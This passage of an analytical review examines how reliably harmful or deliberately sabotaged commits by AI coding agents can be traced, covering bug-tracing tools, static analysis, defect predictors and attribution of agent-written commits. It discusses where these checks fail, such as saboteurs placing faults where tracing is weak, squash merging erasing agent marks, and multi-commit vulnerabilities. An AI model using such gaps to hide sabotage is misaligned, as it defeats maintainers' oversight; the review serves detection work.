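Of these versions, the one without a message is closest to the case of the developer who adds a bounds check under the heading "tidy up". The drop of eight points is fairly small. But that developer also rewrote the whole file, so the agent would have to work out which of the many changed lines fixed a bug, and the experiment did not test this.

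Simple-SZZ-Agent's F1 depended less on the length of the history than on whether the fix and the bug-introducing commit had changed the same function. F1 stayed above 0.80 with up to 1,000 candidate commits and fell to 0.72 beyond that. On the main kernel sample, it was 0.89 when the two commits had changed the same function and 0.75 when they had not. On the Apache fixes, the scores were 0.76 and 0.47.

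Risse and Böhme also examined 13 wrong answers that Simple-SZZ-Agent gave on the 100 newer kernel fixes:

- In four cases, the bug came from a file that the fix did not touch, so the right commit was not among the candidates.
- In three, the agent found the right area of the code but chose a commit that had modified the faulty code instead of the one that introduced the fault.
- In two, it chose a commit within three places of the right one in the history.
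- In three, the developers' tag was itself doubtful.
- One case was too complicated for Risse and Böhme to judge.

They count the other 87 answers as correct, but their breakdown of the same configuration, which excludes runs that ended in an error, lists 83 successes and 13 failures. The breakdown fits the F1 of 0.82 better, so about four of the 87 were probably runs that ended in an error.

A more capable model could avoid some of these mistakes, but not the first four. In the larger samples, the fix and the bug-introducing commit shared no files in 5.5 percent of kernel cases and 13.2 percent of Apache cases. The older methods, which aren't limited to the same candidates, got almost none of these cases right either.

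This is one reason for the lower scores on Apache, where Simple-SZZ-Agent's precision was 0.70 and its recall 0.60. Another is that many Apache bugs have more than one recorded cause, which lowers recall. Apache fixes also tend to be larger. Shi and colleagues found that `git blame` led to an average of 3.3 different commits for an Apache fix and 1.7 for a kernel fix.

### Comparing the three agent tracers

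Shi and colleagues tested AgenticSZZ, and Lyu, Shi and colleagues tested AGENTSZZ, on the same three records that Risse and Böhme used, but with larger samples and different models:

| | Simple-SZZ-Agent | AGENTSZZ | AgenticSZZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Kernel fixes tested | 200 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| F1, kernel | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| F1, GitHub, C/C++ | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
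| F1, GitHub, Java | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| F1, Apache | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| F1 of LLM4SZZ, kernel | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The first column is not directly comparable with the other two because the scores are calculated differently. Risse and Böhme average over the fixes, whereas Lyu, Shi and colleagues pool the commits from all the fixes first. In the earlier example of a tool tested on two fixes, averaging gave an F1 of about 0.68. Pooling gives an F1 of 0.5, because two of the five commits the tool returned are correct and it found two of the three true causes.

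The difference can be just as large on real data. Plain SZZ scores 0.57 on the Java fixes in Risse and Böhme's evaluation and 0.40 in the other two evaluations. Different versions of the software may explain some of that gap, but pooling sharply lowers a tool's score when it returns dozens of commits for a few fixes.

AGENTSZZ and AgenticSZZ are easier to compare with each other, since they use nearly the same fixes and report identical scores for the older methods. AGENTSZZ did better on three of the four sets. But with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model, AgenticSZZ's score on the kernel rose from 0.68 to 0.78, slightly above AGENTSZZ's. It is therefore unclear which design is better, and Shi and colleagues call for testing all three tracers on identical data with the same models.

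An agent using a weak model can do worse than a simple rule. Shi and colleagues compared AgenticSZZ with a rule that returns the most recent commit found by `git blame`. If the fix removes no lines, the rule looks at neighbouring lines instead. The rule scored 0.54 on the kernel, while AgenticSZZ scored 0.50 and 0.51 with the two weakest models, which made fewer checks before accepting a candidate.

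An agent's tools and instructions also affect its recall. Lyu, Shi and colleagues gave mini-SWE-agent, a general-purpose coding agent, the same model and the same information about each fix as AGENTSZZ. Mini-SWE-agent explored at length without settling on an answer, and its recall never exceeded 16 percent on any set. Simple-SZZ-Agent also had general-purpose tools, but it used a stronger model and received the candidate commits in advance.

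AGENTSZZ provides the best evidence on the cases where SZZ fails. Among kernel fixes that only add lines, its recall was 64 percent, compared with 40 percent for LLM4SZZ. Where the bug-introducing commit was not in the history of any file the fix changed, its recall was 43 percent, compared with 16 percent for LLM4SZZ. In 2023, Lyu and colleagues tried GPT-4 on 133 kernel cases of this second kind, and it led to the right commit in 8 percent. Progress has been fast, though AGENTSZZ still misses more than half of these cases.

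AGENTSZZ reported high confidence in 40 of the 50 errors that Lyu, Shi and colleagues examined. In 24 of the 50, it had chosen a plausible commit close to the right one. In another 11, it had stopped at a later, related commit, such as a refactoring. A person checking one of these answers would find a commit that did change the relevant code, and might well accept it.

### From accidental bugs to sabotage

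These results are encouraging for premise 2, that a fix leads back to the commit that caused the harm. On kernel fixes, the best tracers achieve about 80 percent, the figure used earlier as an illustration. For Apache projects, 60 to 70 percent is more realistic.

There is a good argument that the scores carry over to deliberate harm. The tracers use only the code, the commit messages and the history, so they should be equally likely to find the commit that created `name_at` whether or not the agent left out the bounds check on purpose.

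The argument works for a single pair of identical changes, but the benchmark scores are averages over many different bugs. Simple-SZZ-Agent's F1 ranges from 0.47 to 0.89 depending on the project and on how closely the fix and its cause are related in the code. A saboteur chooses where to put the fault, so the mix of easy and hard cases could be quite different from that of accidental bugs, which would change the average. Nobody has measured by how much, because none of the benchmarks is known to contain any deliberate sabotage.

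Somebody had also found, fixed and documented every bug in the benchmarks. The evaluations start the tracer from a genuine fix, but in practice something has to identify the fixes first. Lyu and colleagues cite a finding by Herbold and colleagues that about half of the commits SZZ identified as bug fixes were not, mainly because people had labelled other requests as bugs. SZZ also missed about a fifth of the real fixes. If half of the supposed fixes are genuine, a tracer that finds the right commit for about 80 percent of genuine fixes will find it for only about 40 of every 100 commits it starts from. A language model could probably identify fixes more accurately, but these evaluations did not test that step.

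Accuracy also depends on the kind of project. Agent tracers have been tested only on C, C++ and Java, and much of the evidence comes from the kernel, whose developers write unusually informative commit messages. Rosa and colleagues included Python and JavaScript but tested only the older variants. For a young Python or JavaScript project with large commits and terse messages, the Apache results are probably a better guide than the kernel results, though even they may be too optimistic.

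The manual check of 383 kernel fixes showed that the commit a developer names is sometimes not the one that caused the bug. Risse and Böhme accept that their agents may succeed by matching text without understanding the bug, but argue that this doesn't matter, because the task in practice is to name the commit a developer would name. That is reasonable for helping kernel maintainers fill in their tags, but an investigator of sabotage needs the commit that actually did the harm.

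Wrong answers also do more harm in such an investigation. A maintainer who receives a wrong tag can correct it, whereas an investigator might suspect the wrong agent and spend days searching its other work. At a precision of about 0.8, roughly one in five of the commits a tracer names would be wrong. The tracer's output may show the same confidence for those as for the correct ones, so someone would have to read each named commit and confirm that it caused the bug before using it as evidence against its author.

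## Harmful changes that no fix has revealed

The recall figures for tracing cover only bugs that somebody has already fixed. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that these figures leave out. In December 2024 the agent Devin wrote a request to a web service without a time limit, so the program may wait forever if the service doesn't respond. The line was still in the project's latest version when Liu and colleagues checked, so there was no fix from which a tracer could have found the commit.

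The share of harmful changes that get a recognisable fix, as premise 1 requires, sets an upper limit on what any tracer can find.

### The chance of finding a harmful commit

The chance that tracing finds a harmful commit within a given period is the product of three numbers:

chance of a fix in the period × chance that the search recognises the fix × chance that the tracer gets from the fix to the right commit

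Suppose a project contains 100 harmful commits, and developers fix 60 of them within the period. If a search of the history recognises 82 percent of the fixes, the tracer receives about 49. Simple-SZZ-Agent had a recall of 81 percent on Risse and Böhme's main kernel sample, the best of the tracers they tested on it. At that rate, it would find about 40 of the harmful commits. It would miss the other 60 because developers hadn't fixed 40 of them, the search overlooked the fixes for about 11, and the tracer failed on about 9.

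The total falls to about 29 with plain SZZ, which had 58 percent recall on the kernel, and to about 30 with Simple-SZZ-Agent, which had 60 percent recall on Apache projects. Even a perfect tracer would find only 49, or 60 if every fix were also recognized.

Only the tracing figures in this example are measurements. The 82 percent is a plausible assumption. *Are Multi-language Design Smells Fault-prone?* (2020) cites a recall of 78.2 percent and a precision of 87.3 percent for finding fixes by keywords in commit messages. Precision can be much lower. For *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019), experts read a sample of 400 commits from an earlier study and concluded that 36 percent of the supposed fixes were not fixes. One mislabelled message was "better error messages", which contains a keyword but describes no bug.

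Developers' own tags are more precise, but an investigator who relied on them alone would miss many fixes. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) counted about 448,000 kernel commits that mention "fix" in some form. Only 28 percent had a `Fixes:` tag, though many of the others presumably fixed no bug.

*Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) recommends favouring precision when the labels are meant for SZZ, because every false fix leads SZZ to wrongly flag commits as the source of a bug. This is good advice for building a research dataset, but the drawback in a search for sabotage is that a stricter labelling method will usually miss more of the real fixes.

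### How long bugs stay in the code

Whether 60 fixes out of 100 is realistic depends on the length of the period and the kind of fault. Some faults surface quickly. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Pytest, a testing tool for Python, that made it recognise separate Python installations by a standard marker file. The change passed review, but installations made with conda, a package manager, don't contain that file, and 23 days after the merge users were reporting widespread breakage. A fix followed two days later.

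Patel and colleagues collected 212 pairs of a flawed pull request and its later fix from 35 popular projects. The median gap between the two was 88 days, the mean was 158, and the longest was 1,215. These gaps are probably shorter than typical because both pull requests had to fall between 2021 and 2026, which excludes very old bugs.

Much of the delay seems to come before anyone reports the bug. Patel and colleagues also examined 947 fixed bugs in Django, a framework for building websites, and found a median of 5.3 days from report to fix. But 22 percent of the bugs took more than a month, and the median for those was 121 days.

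Kernel bugs last longer. Among about 124,000 that Qu traced through `Fixes:` tags, the median lifetime was 0.7 years and the mean 2.1 years. Developers fixed 57 percent within a year, but 13.5 percent lasted more than five years. In August 2006, a developer fixing a deadlock introduced a slow memory leak in the kernel's networking code that lasted until August 2025. A developer had to run a particular test script in a loop for about twenty minutes to reproduce it.

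Security vulnerabilities take even longer to surface. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 5,914 of them in eleven large projects written mainly in C or C++. They had to estimate when most of the vulnerabilities were introduced. For each fix, they ran `git blame` on the removed lines and on certain lines next to the added ones, then averaged the dates of the commits it returned, weighting each commit by how many lines led to it. For example, if three lines lead to a commit from day 0 and one line leads to a commit from day 400, the estimated date is day 100.

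A single estimate of this kind is typically wrong by more than 900 days, so it would be no use as evidence against an agent. Most of the errors cancel out in an average, however. On 1,171 vulnerabilities with known origins, the estimated mean lifetime was only 117 days too long. An earlier method by Li and Paxson, which used the most recent commit that `git blame` returned, gave a mean that was 347 days too short on the same data. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) quotes Li and Paxson's figure of 438 days for the typical project, which is best read as a minimum because their method underestimates lifetimes.

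| Project | Mean lifetime of a vulnerability (days) | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (web browser) | 758 | 585 |
| Firefox (web browser) | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| Tcpdump (network monitor) | 3,169 | 3,236 |
| All eleven projects | 1,501 | 1,078 |

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which the share fixed within time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the mean lifetime. With a mean of 1,501 days, developers would fix about 22 percent of vulnerabilities within a year and 60 percent in nearly four years.

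These lifetimes can replace the assumed 60 percent in the calculation. Simple-SZZ-Agent would find about 38 of 100 harmful commits within a year if they surface as quickly as ordinary kernel bugs, and about 14 if they surface as slowly as vulnerabilities. Both figures are too high because the datasets contain only faults that somebody eventually fixed.

It isn't clear which of the two figures better fits sabotage. Users would probably report a change that breaks their work about as fast as they reported the Pytest bug. A change that only helps an intruder is more like a vulnerability, because most users have no reason to encounter it.

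Lifetimes may also be getting shorter. According to *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), a post on a FreeBSD forum, developers used to fix around 500 catalogued vulnerabilities per kernel release, but the number has been above 1,000 since Linux 7.0, as people use AI models to search the code. The average age of fixed bugs could still rise for a while, because these searches also find very old bugs. Qu's data show a similar pattern, with a mean lifetime of 2.8 years for bugs fixed in 2025, compared with 2.1 years for the whole history.

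### Why recent commits look cleaner

Because of these delays, a count of traced bugs makes recent commits look better than old ones. Suppose an agent makes 100 vulnerable commits on 1 January 2024 and another 100 on 1 January 2026. With the same exponential distribution, developers will have fixed about 52 from the first batch and 22 from the second by 1 January 2027. The second batch has fewer fixes only because developers have had one year to find and fix its vulnerabilities instead of three, but the count makes the agent look much improved. Statisticians call this right-censoring, because the observation stops before all the events have happened.

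Comparing the average lifetimes of bugs introduced in different years can be misleading, as Qu's data show. Kernel bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, and those introduced in 2022 lasted 0.8 years, but Qu points out that a bug from 2022 can't have lasted ten years yet. Qu prefers to compare the share of bugs found within a year, which rose from 0 percent for 2010 to 69 percent for 2022, and calls the rise real progress.

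That comparison has problems too. The kernel's `Fixes:` tags in their present form date only from 2013, so a bug introduced in 2010 and fixed in 2011 would normally be missing from the data. The 0 percent is therefore almost no evidence of how quickly developers found bugs in 2010. The 69 percent is probably too high, because it leaves out the bugs from 2022 that nobody has found yet. Developers likely do find bugs faster now, because automated testing of the kernel has become much better, but these figures can't show how much faster.

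Nearly all commits by agents are recent. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), a census of more than 180 million repositories, found that GitHub Copilot's agent made its first commits in November 2024 and Claude Code made its first in March 2025. Even the oldest of these commits are only about two years old, half the mean lifetime of a vulnerability.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that the share of pull requests containing commits that SZZ-style tracing linked to bugs fell over time, and suggested that better models might be part of the reason. That may be right, but a shorter follow-up for newer pull requests would produce the same decline. A fairer test would count only bugs fixed within a set period after each commit, such as 180 days, and exclude commits younger than that. It would still miss faults that take longer to surface.

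### Checking the code before and after a commit

Static analysis can flag a harmful change before anyone has fixed it. A static analyser examines code without running it and reports anything that matches its list of known bad patterns. Comparing its reports on the files from just before and just after a commit shows which of these problems the commit introduced.

Liu and colleagues did this for 302,579 commits marked as coming from one of five assistants: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. The commits came from 6,299 public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, and the analysis covered Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. They counted an issue as introduced if it appeared only in the later version and was on a line that the commit had changed. They matched issues by rule and message as well as position, because inserting a line moves everything below it.

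| Type of issue | Issues introduced | Share of issues | Commits affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 27,677 |

A code smell, such as an unused variable, makes code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. The remaining issues matter most here, and they occur in few commits. The correctness issues average more than 17 per affected commit, and 23,856 of them are undefined names. One missing definition can presumably trigger the warning wherever the program uses the name, so the number of commits is a better guide than the number of issues. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that about 86 percent were real.

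Static analysis can report some faults long before anyone fixes them. In Firecrawl, a tool that collects text from websites, Devin passed an undefined variable, `cache`, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days, but an analyser could have reported it as soon as the commit arrived. An analyser could also have reported the missing time limit, which nobody has fixed.

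Liu and colleagues then checked the latest version of each project for 464,900 of the issues and found that 22.7 percent were still there. The share remaining was 21.3 percent for issues less than three months old, 28.2 and 19.4 percent for the next two age groups, and 22.8 percent for issues more than nine months old. If developers had been clearing issues at a steady rate, the oldest group would have had the smallest share remaining, so it seems that most of the issues that go away do so within three months.

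Developers may not have noticed and repaired the other 77 percent. Liu and colleagues counted a file's issues as resolved if somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file. Most of the issues are code smells, which an automatic tool or a routine clean-up can remove. So the 77 percent can't replace the assumed 60 percent in the detection product.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) found a similar mix by running the analyser SonarQube before and after 1,210 merged pull requests in which agents fixed bugs in Python projects. About 16 percent of the pull requests introduced at least one issue. Of the 1,190 issues introduced, 89 percent were code smells, 83 were pieces of security-sensitive code that a person should check, 48 were bugs, and none were vulnerabilities. The differences between agents mostly disappeared once the study adjusted for the size of the changes.

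Results like these might reveal a systematic flaw even if no one has fixed it. Claude Code wrote only 15 of the 1,210 pull requests but made 16 of the 23 function calls with the wrong number of arguments. This could be a habit, but one of its pull requests had 35 issues, so a single bad change could also account for most of these calls. An investigator would need to count the affected pull requests to tell which explanation is more likely.

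Static analysis misses anything its rules don't describe. The cinema's `age > 65` is valid code, and it is wrong only because it contradicts the price list, which an analyser doesn't have. The same is true of ages recorded in months. An analyser would catch the flaw in the toy function `name_at` only if it had a rule about unchecked positions. When Cynthia and colleagues found no vulnerabilities, it meant only that none of SonarQube's vulnerability rules had matched.

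Many real defects probably make a program give a wrong result rather than crash. In 129 of the 212 cases that Patel and colleagues collected, the test for the later fix failed because of a wrong result. A tool can recognise such a result only if it has some way to determine the right one.

### Scoring a commit when it arrives

Just-in-time defect prediction uses statistical patterns in past commits to estimate how likely a new commit is to contain a bug, so it doesn't need a rule for each kind of fault. Kamei and colleagues proposed a widely used version in 2013. It uses 14 measurements in five groups, according to *Raise or Check?* (2026): how widely the change spreads across files, its size, its purpose (such as whether it fixes a bug), the history of the files, and the author's experience.

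To build a predictor, researchers take a project's past commits, label each one as bug-introducing or clean, and fit a model that separates the two groups. A common choice is logistic regression, which calculates the risk as 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is a weighted sum of the measurements plus a constant. Fitting the model sets the weights.

The simplest predictors need very little information. LApredict, which *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025) counts among the leading ones, uses only the number of lines added. As an illustration, if *z* were −3 + 0.01 × lines added, a commit of 400 lines would have a risk of 73 percent and a commit of 20 lines a risk of 6 percent. The two lines of `name_at` would score about 5 percent, whether or not they were meant to do harm.

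Newer predictors also use the code itself as input. *ReDef* (2025) cites a comparison in which predictors based on language models for code consistently beat older neural networks. Qu's predictor, VulnBERT, combines such a model with 51 hand-written measurements, including whether a change acquires a lock without releasing it. Qu trained it on kernel data up to 2023 and tested it on data from 2024. VulnBERT caught 92.2 percent of the bug-introducing commits and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of the safe ones. The language model alone caught 89.2 percent but flagged nearly half of the safe commits, apparently because it had learned to treat large changes as dangerous.

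VulnBERT's precision was 98.7 percent, which fits the other two figures only if about half of the test commits had introduced bugs. In real projects the share is much lower. *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* lists several where it ranges from about 5 to 19 percent, so a larger share of VulnBERT's warnings would be false alarms there. VulnBERT also rated the 2006 commit that caused the 19-year memory leak at 72 percent risk, but the commit predates the training cutoff, so it may have been in the training data.

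Meta already uses a predictor to decide which AI-written changes need a human reviewer. The company trained the predictor, called the Diff Risk Score, mainly to predict production incidents, meaning failures in the running service (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). In the paper's example, flagging 10 percent of changes catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. Some AI-written changes can skip human review if they score in the safer half and pass other checks, including a review by a language model.

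Changes that went through this process caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. The process selects changes for their low risk, so a large difference is unsurprising and doesn't show how many harmful changes the predictor would catch.

Public evidence on agents' commits is thin. Three studies from 2026 score agents' pull requests on arrival, but all of them predict something other than bugs:

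- *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) predicts which of 33,707 pull requests by agents will attract the most reviews and comments. Given one pull request from that group and one from outside it, the model ranks them correctly about 96 percent of the time.
- *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) predicts whether a project will accept a pull request, with an F1 above 0.95.
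- *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) tries to predict which security-related pull requests by agents a project will reject, and treats rejection as a sign of risk.

High scores on these tasks don't carry over to harmful changes. A well-presented pull request with a hidden fault could be easy to review and quickly accepted, so all three models could rate it favourably.

An author's experience is also hard to interpret when the author is an agent. An agent's account may have thousands of commits after a few weeks, and its owner can replace the underlying model without changing the name. For one class of AI-written changes, Meta instead requires each set of instructions given to the AI to have a 60-day record with no incidents and few reverts. This rule is sensible for faults that show up quickly, but the median delay in Patel and colleagues' sample was 88 days, so a set of instructions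 could pass while most of its faults were still undiscovered.

### What predictors learn from SZZ

Defect predictors usually get their labels from SZZ. According to *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022), 8 of the 15 public datasets for defect prediction in August 2019 had labels from the original SZZ algorithm. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) warns that faults in such shared datasets affect all the research that reuses the data.

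Bug-introducing commits that SZZ can't trace, such as the one that created `name_at`, go into the training data as clean. A predictor trained on enough of them would learn that commits of that kind are safe. Commits are also labeled clean if nobody has discovered their bugs yet or if the search overlooked their fixes. *ApacheJIT* (2022), a large dataset of Apache commits, keeps only the latest of several possible fixes for each bug and acknowledges that this leaves some bug-introducing commits with the wrong label. SZZ can also wrongly label a harmless refactoring as bug-introducing.

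How much this matters is uncertain. *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* cites an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which labelling errors from the AG-SZZ variant significantly reduced predictors' accuracy, while errors from the original SZZ and MA-SZZ made little difference. Random errors may largely average out in training, but SZZ's failures on cases like the missing bounds check are not random, so they may not average out.

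Labels based on incident reports also miss some harmful changes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, used the company's incident reports to label 149 of 2,980 commits as risky. Experts confirmed the links from 2024 between reports and commits. These labels are probably more reliable than SZZ's, but they cover only faults serious enough to cause an incident that somebody investigated.

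The labels also arrive late. A new agent has no history of fixed bugs on which to train a predictor, and a predictor trained on human commits may not work well on the agent's. Even among human developers, the kinds of change that cause bugs shift over time, as *KG-Commit* (2026) notes, and predictors get worse as they age.

A predictor that scores one commit at a time can also miss vulnerabilities introduced across several commits. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that, on average, at least four commits contribute to a vulnerability, and each could look harmless on its own.

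A high score is also only a reason to look more closely at a change. *Raise or Check?* proposes using the score to decide which changes get extra fuzzing, which means automatically running the software on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. A failure would be direct evidence of a fault and could come long before any user reported one.

In the worked case, tracing missed 60 of the 100 harmful commits. If a predictor did as well on those 60 as in Meta's example, it would flag 36 of them, along with nearly a tenth of all the harmless commits. It would probably do worse, because it would have been trained on bugs that somebody had fixed and SZZ had traced, and two-thirds of these 60 commits contain faults that nobody has fixed.

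## Do agents' commits lead to more bugs than human commits?

Human developers also introduce bugs, so a count of flaws in agents' commits is hard to interpret without a human count to compare it with. Published comparisons that traced fixes back to the commits that introduced the bugs found that agents did as well as humans or slightly better, while some that measured quality in other ways found that agents did worse. All of these comparisons depend on identifying which commits agents wrote (premise 3), and they do so using marks that the agents leave.

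### Four kinds of trace

Khosravani and Mockus sort the traces that agents leave in a project into four kinds:

| Trace | How it works | Example | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | The agent commits under its own name and email address | OpenHands | 100% |
| Message signature | The commit message contains a standard phrase or names the agent as co-author | "Generated by Replit" | 90.5% |
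| Author-name tag | A developer's name has a suffix that identifies the tool | "(aider)" | 86.8% |
| Configuration file | The project contains a file of settings or instructions for the agent | `.cursorrules` for Cursor | 92.0% |

The precision estimates come from checking samples of 38 to 95 matches from December 2025 to April 2026. Bot accounts are the most reliable trace because the search looks for an exact address. Searching for names is less reliable because some human developers are called Claude.

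Searching for only one kind of trace can miss most of an agent's commits. Using all their methods combined, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data up to late 2025. They found 28,154 of these (3.3 percent) through the bot account and the rest through message signatures. A researcher who looked only for the account would have counted the other 97 percent as human. The total is still a minimum, because it leaves out any commit without a recognisable mark.

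The tool Aider is easier to detect from a tag in the commit author's name than from its configuration file. The tag led to 355 developers and 25,215 commits, while only four projects in the same data had the file.

Configuration files show that a project has set up an agent, but not which commits the agent wrote. Of 21,078 projects with a configuration file for Claude, 36 percent had no commits marked as Claude's in the same period. Some of these projects may have used Claude without marking its commits, and others may never have used it after adding the file.

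A signature also doesn't prove that the agent wrote the whole commit. Khosravani and Mockus read 146 correctly matched commits and judged that seven were written by humans who credited the agent as co-author. That error is small when counting agent commits, but it matters when investigating who wrote a particular line.

### How merging removes the marks

Many projects use squash merging, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one new commit on the main branch. The original commits, with their separate authors and messages, don't become part of the main branch's history. If the new commit's message leaves out the agent's signature, `git blame` will lead to a commit that appears to be written entirely by a human.

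The effect depends on where an agent leaves its mark. OpenAI's Codex often commits under the developer's own account, so its main mark is the branch name, which belongs to the pull request and isn't stored in the commit. Claude Code usually signs the commit itself. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit counts with AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub, and got almost opposite rankings:

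| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The two columns cover somewhat different periods, but that doesn't explain the pattern. When Khosravani and Mockus limited their sample of Claude Code commits to the months AIDev covers, pull request searches still missed 79 percent of the projects found through commits. Commit searches found only 37 of the 84,704 projects with Codex pull requests.

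A study of "agents" based on pull requests is therefore mostly about Codex, while one based on commits is mostly about Copilot and Claude Code. The kind of work also differs. Devin's work can be identified in both, and new features made up 45 percent of its classified pull requests but 21 percent of its classified commits. Bug fixes made up 27 percent of the pull requests and 46 percent of the commits. So two studies of the same agent could reach different conclusions about its bugs just because one sampled pull requests and the other commits.

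Squash merging also makes an investigation harder because it combines the agent's code and any corrections a reviewer made before the merge into one commit under one author. Such corrections are common. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Claude Code in which 45.1 percent of the merged pull requests had needed further changes after submission.

### Identifying an agent without its marks

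If the marks are gone, the commit's content is the remaining evidence of whether an agent wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues tested how reliable that evidence is, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects. They labelled commits by their marks, removed the marks, and trained programs to tell agents' commits from human ones in projects not used in training.

Given one random commit by an agent and one by a human, the best program rated the agent's commit as more likely to be agent-written about 86 percent of the time. But its precision was only 0.33, partly because agents wrote just 5.9 percent of the commits in the test. In a project with 1,000 commits, 59 of them by agents, the program would flag about 88 as agent-written, of which about 29 would be by agents and 59 by humans.

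Most of the signal came from the length of the commit message. In a typical project, the median message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for humans. The code itself was much less useful. Among commits of similar size from the same project and month, the programs did little better than chance for Claude Code. They also did badly on agents missing from their training data. One program trained only on other agents flagged 0.5 percent of Claude Code's commits. Human messages have become longer too, so message length may become a weaker clue.

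A score like this could help a maintainer decide what to read first, but it is far too weak as evidence against an agent. Horikawa and colleagues describe one such dispute, in which the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request of 95 files and 8,770 added lines as probably AI-generated. The commits carried no agent's mark, and the contributor said that AI tools had only provided autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the evidence didn't settle who was right.

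Horikawa and colleagues recommend that coding tools record authorship when they make the commit, in a signed form that survives squash merging, partly because users can change or switch off the marks that currently identify agent commits. Without such a record, every study that compares agent commits with human ones is actually comparing marked commits with unmarked ones.

### Tracing bugs to agents and humans

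Mazloomzadeh and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They took 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by humans from popular Python projects. They split the time between each project's first and last agent pull requests into four equal periods, and sampled the same number of agent and human pull requests from each period. They found later fix commits by searching for words such as "crash" and "broken". Then they traced the fixes back to the commits that introduced the bugs, using the version of SZZ in PyDriller, a library for reading Git histories, and counted the pull requests that contained at least one such commit.

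The agents had the lower rate in all four quarters. The p-values, which give the chance of a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal, were 0.56, 0.11, 0.18 and 0.02. Only the last is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it is weak evidence alone because four tests have about a 19 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. But combining the four quarters, weighted by approximate size, gives a p-value of about 0.005 if the pull requests are independent. The difference in the traced rates is therefore probably real, though it may not come from better code.

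Mazloomzadeh and colleagues call the effect negligible because Cramér's V, a standard measure of effect size, was only 0.068 in the fourth quarter. That label can be misleading for uncommon events. If 10 percent of pull requests contained a bug-introducing commit, a V of 0.068 would mean about 8 percent for agents and 12 percent for humans, a difference most project owners would care about.

Khosravani and Mockus used a cruder form of tracing on far more data. For each bug fix by a human, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. They divided the share of fixes that followed an agent's commit by the agent's share of all commits in the project. A ratio of 1 means agents' commits come before fixes as often as expected by chance. If an agent made 30 percent of the commits but its commits came before only 10 percent of the fixes, the ratio would be 0.33.

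| Agent | Ratio for bug fixes | Agent's commits reverted | Human commits reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.33 | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| OpenHands | 0.38 | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Aider | 0.56 | 0.17% | 0.90% |

There are several reasons to distrust the agents' very good results in the first column. The most serious is that the ratio counts only fixes by humans. Suppose that agents make 40 percent of a project's commits and cause 40 of its 100 bugs, so they are as error-prone as the humans. If agents fix 70 percent of the agents' bugs and 20 percent of the humans' bugs, the humans are left to fix 12 agent bugs and 48 human bugs. Agent bugs then account for 20 percent of the fixes by humans, which is half the agents' share of commits, so the ratio is 0.5.

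The split in this example is invented, but developers plausibly do ask an agent to repair what it has just written. Agents also fix a lot of bugs. In the same data, 55.4 percent of Claude Code's commits contained words associated with bug fixes, compared with 41.8 percent of human commits in the same projects.

The previous commit to a file may also have nothing to do with the bug. To check this, Khosravani and Mockus ran ordinary line-by-line SZZ on 357 pairs of a fix and a file, and the two methods agreed for 99 percent of them on whether the responsible author was an agent or a human. But line-by-line SZZ attributed the bug to an agent in only 1.1 percent of the pairs, or about four, so a method that always labeled the author "human" would have agreed with it almost as often.

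Finally, 15 to 46 percent of later commits were missing from the data, so there were often other commits between a fix and the commit that seemed to come just before it. Khosravani and Mockus call these ratios "the weakest evidence" among their measures of quality.

The revert rates don't depend on finding the right earlier commit in this way. Claude Code and Aider had lower rates than humans, and OpenHands had a higher one. But reverts are an imperfect sign of bugs, because teams revert working changes they no longer want and fix many faulty ones without reverting them. Someone who works closely with an agent may also discard its bad attempts before committing, which would lower the revert rate without making the agent any better.

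### Code that soon changes

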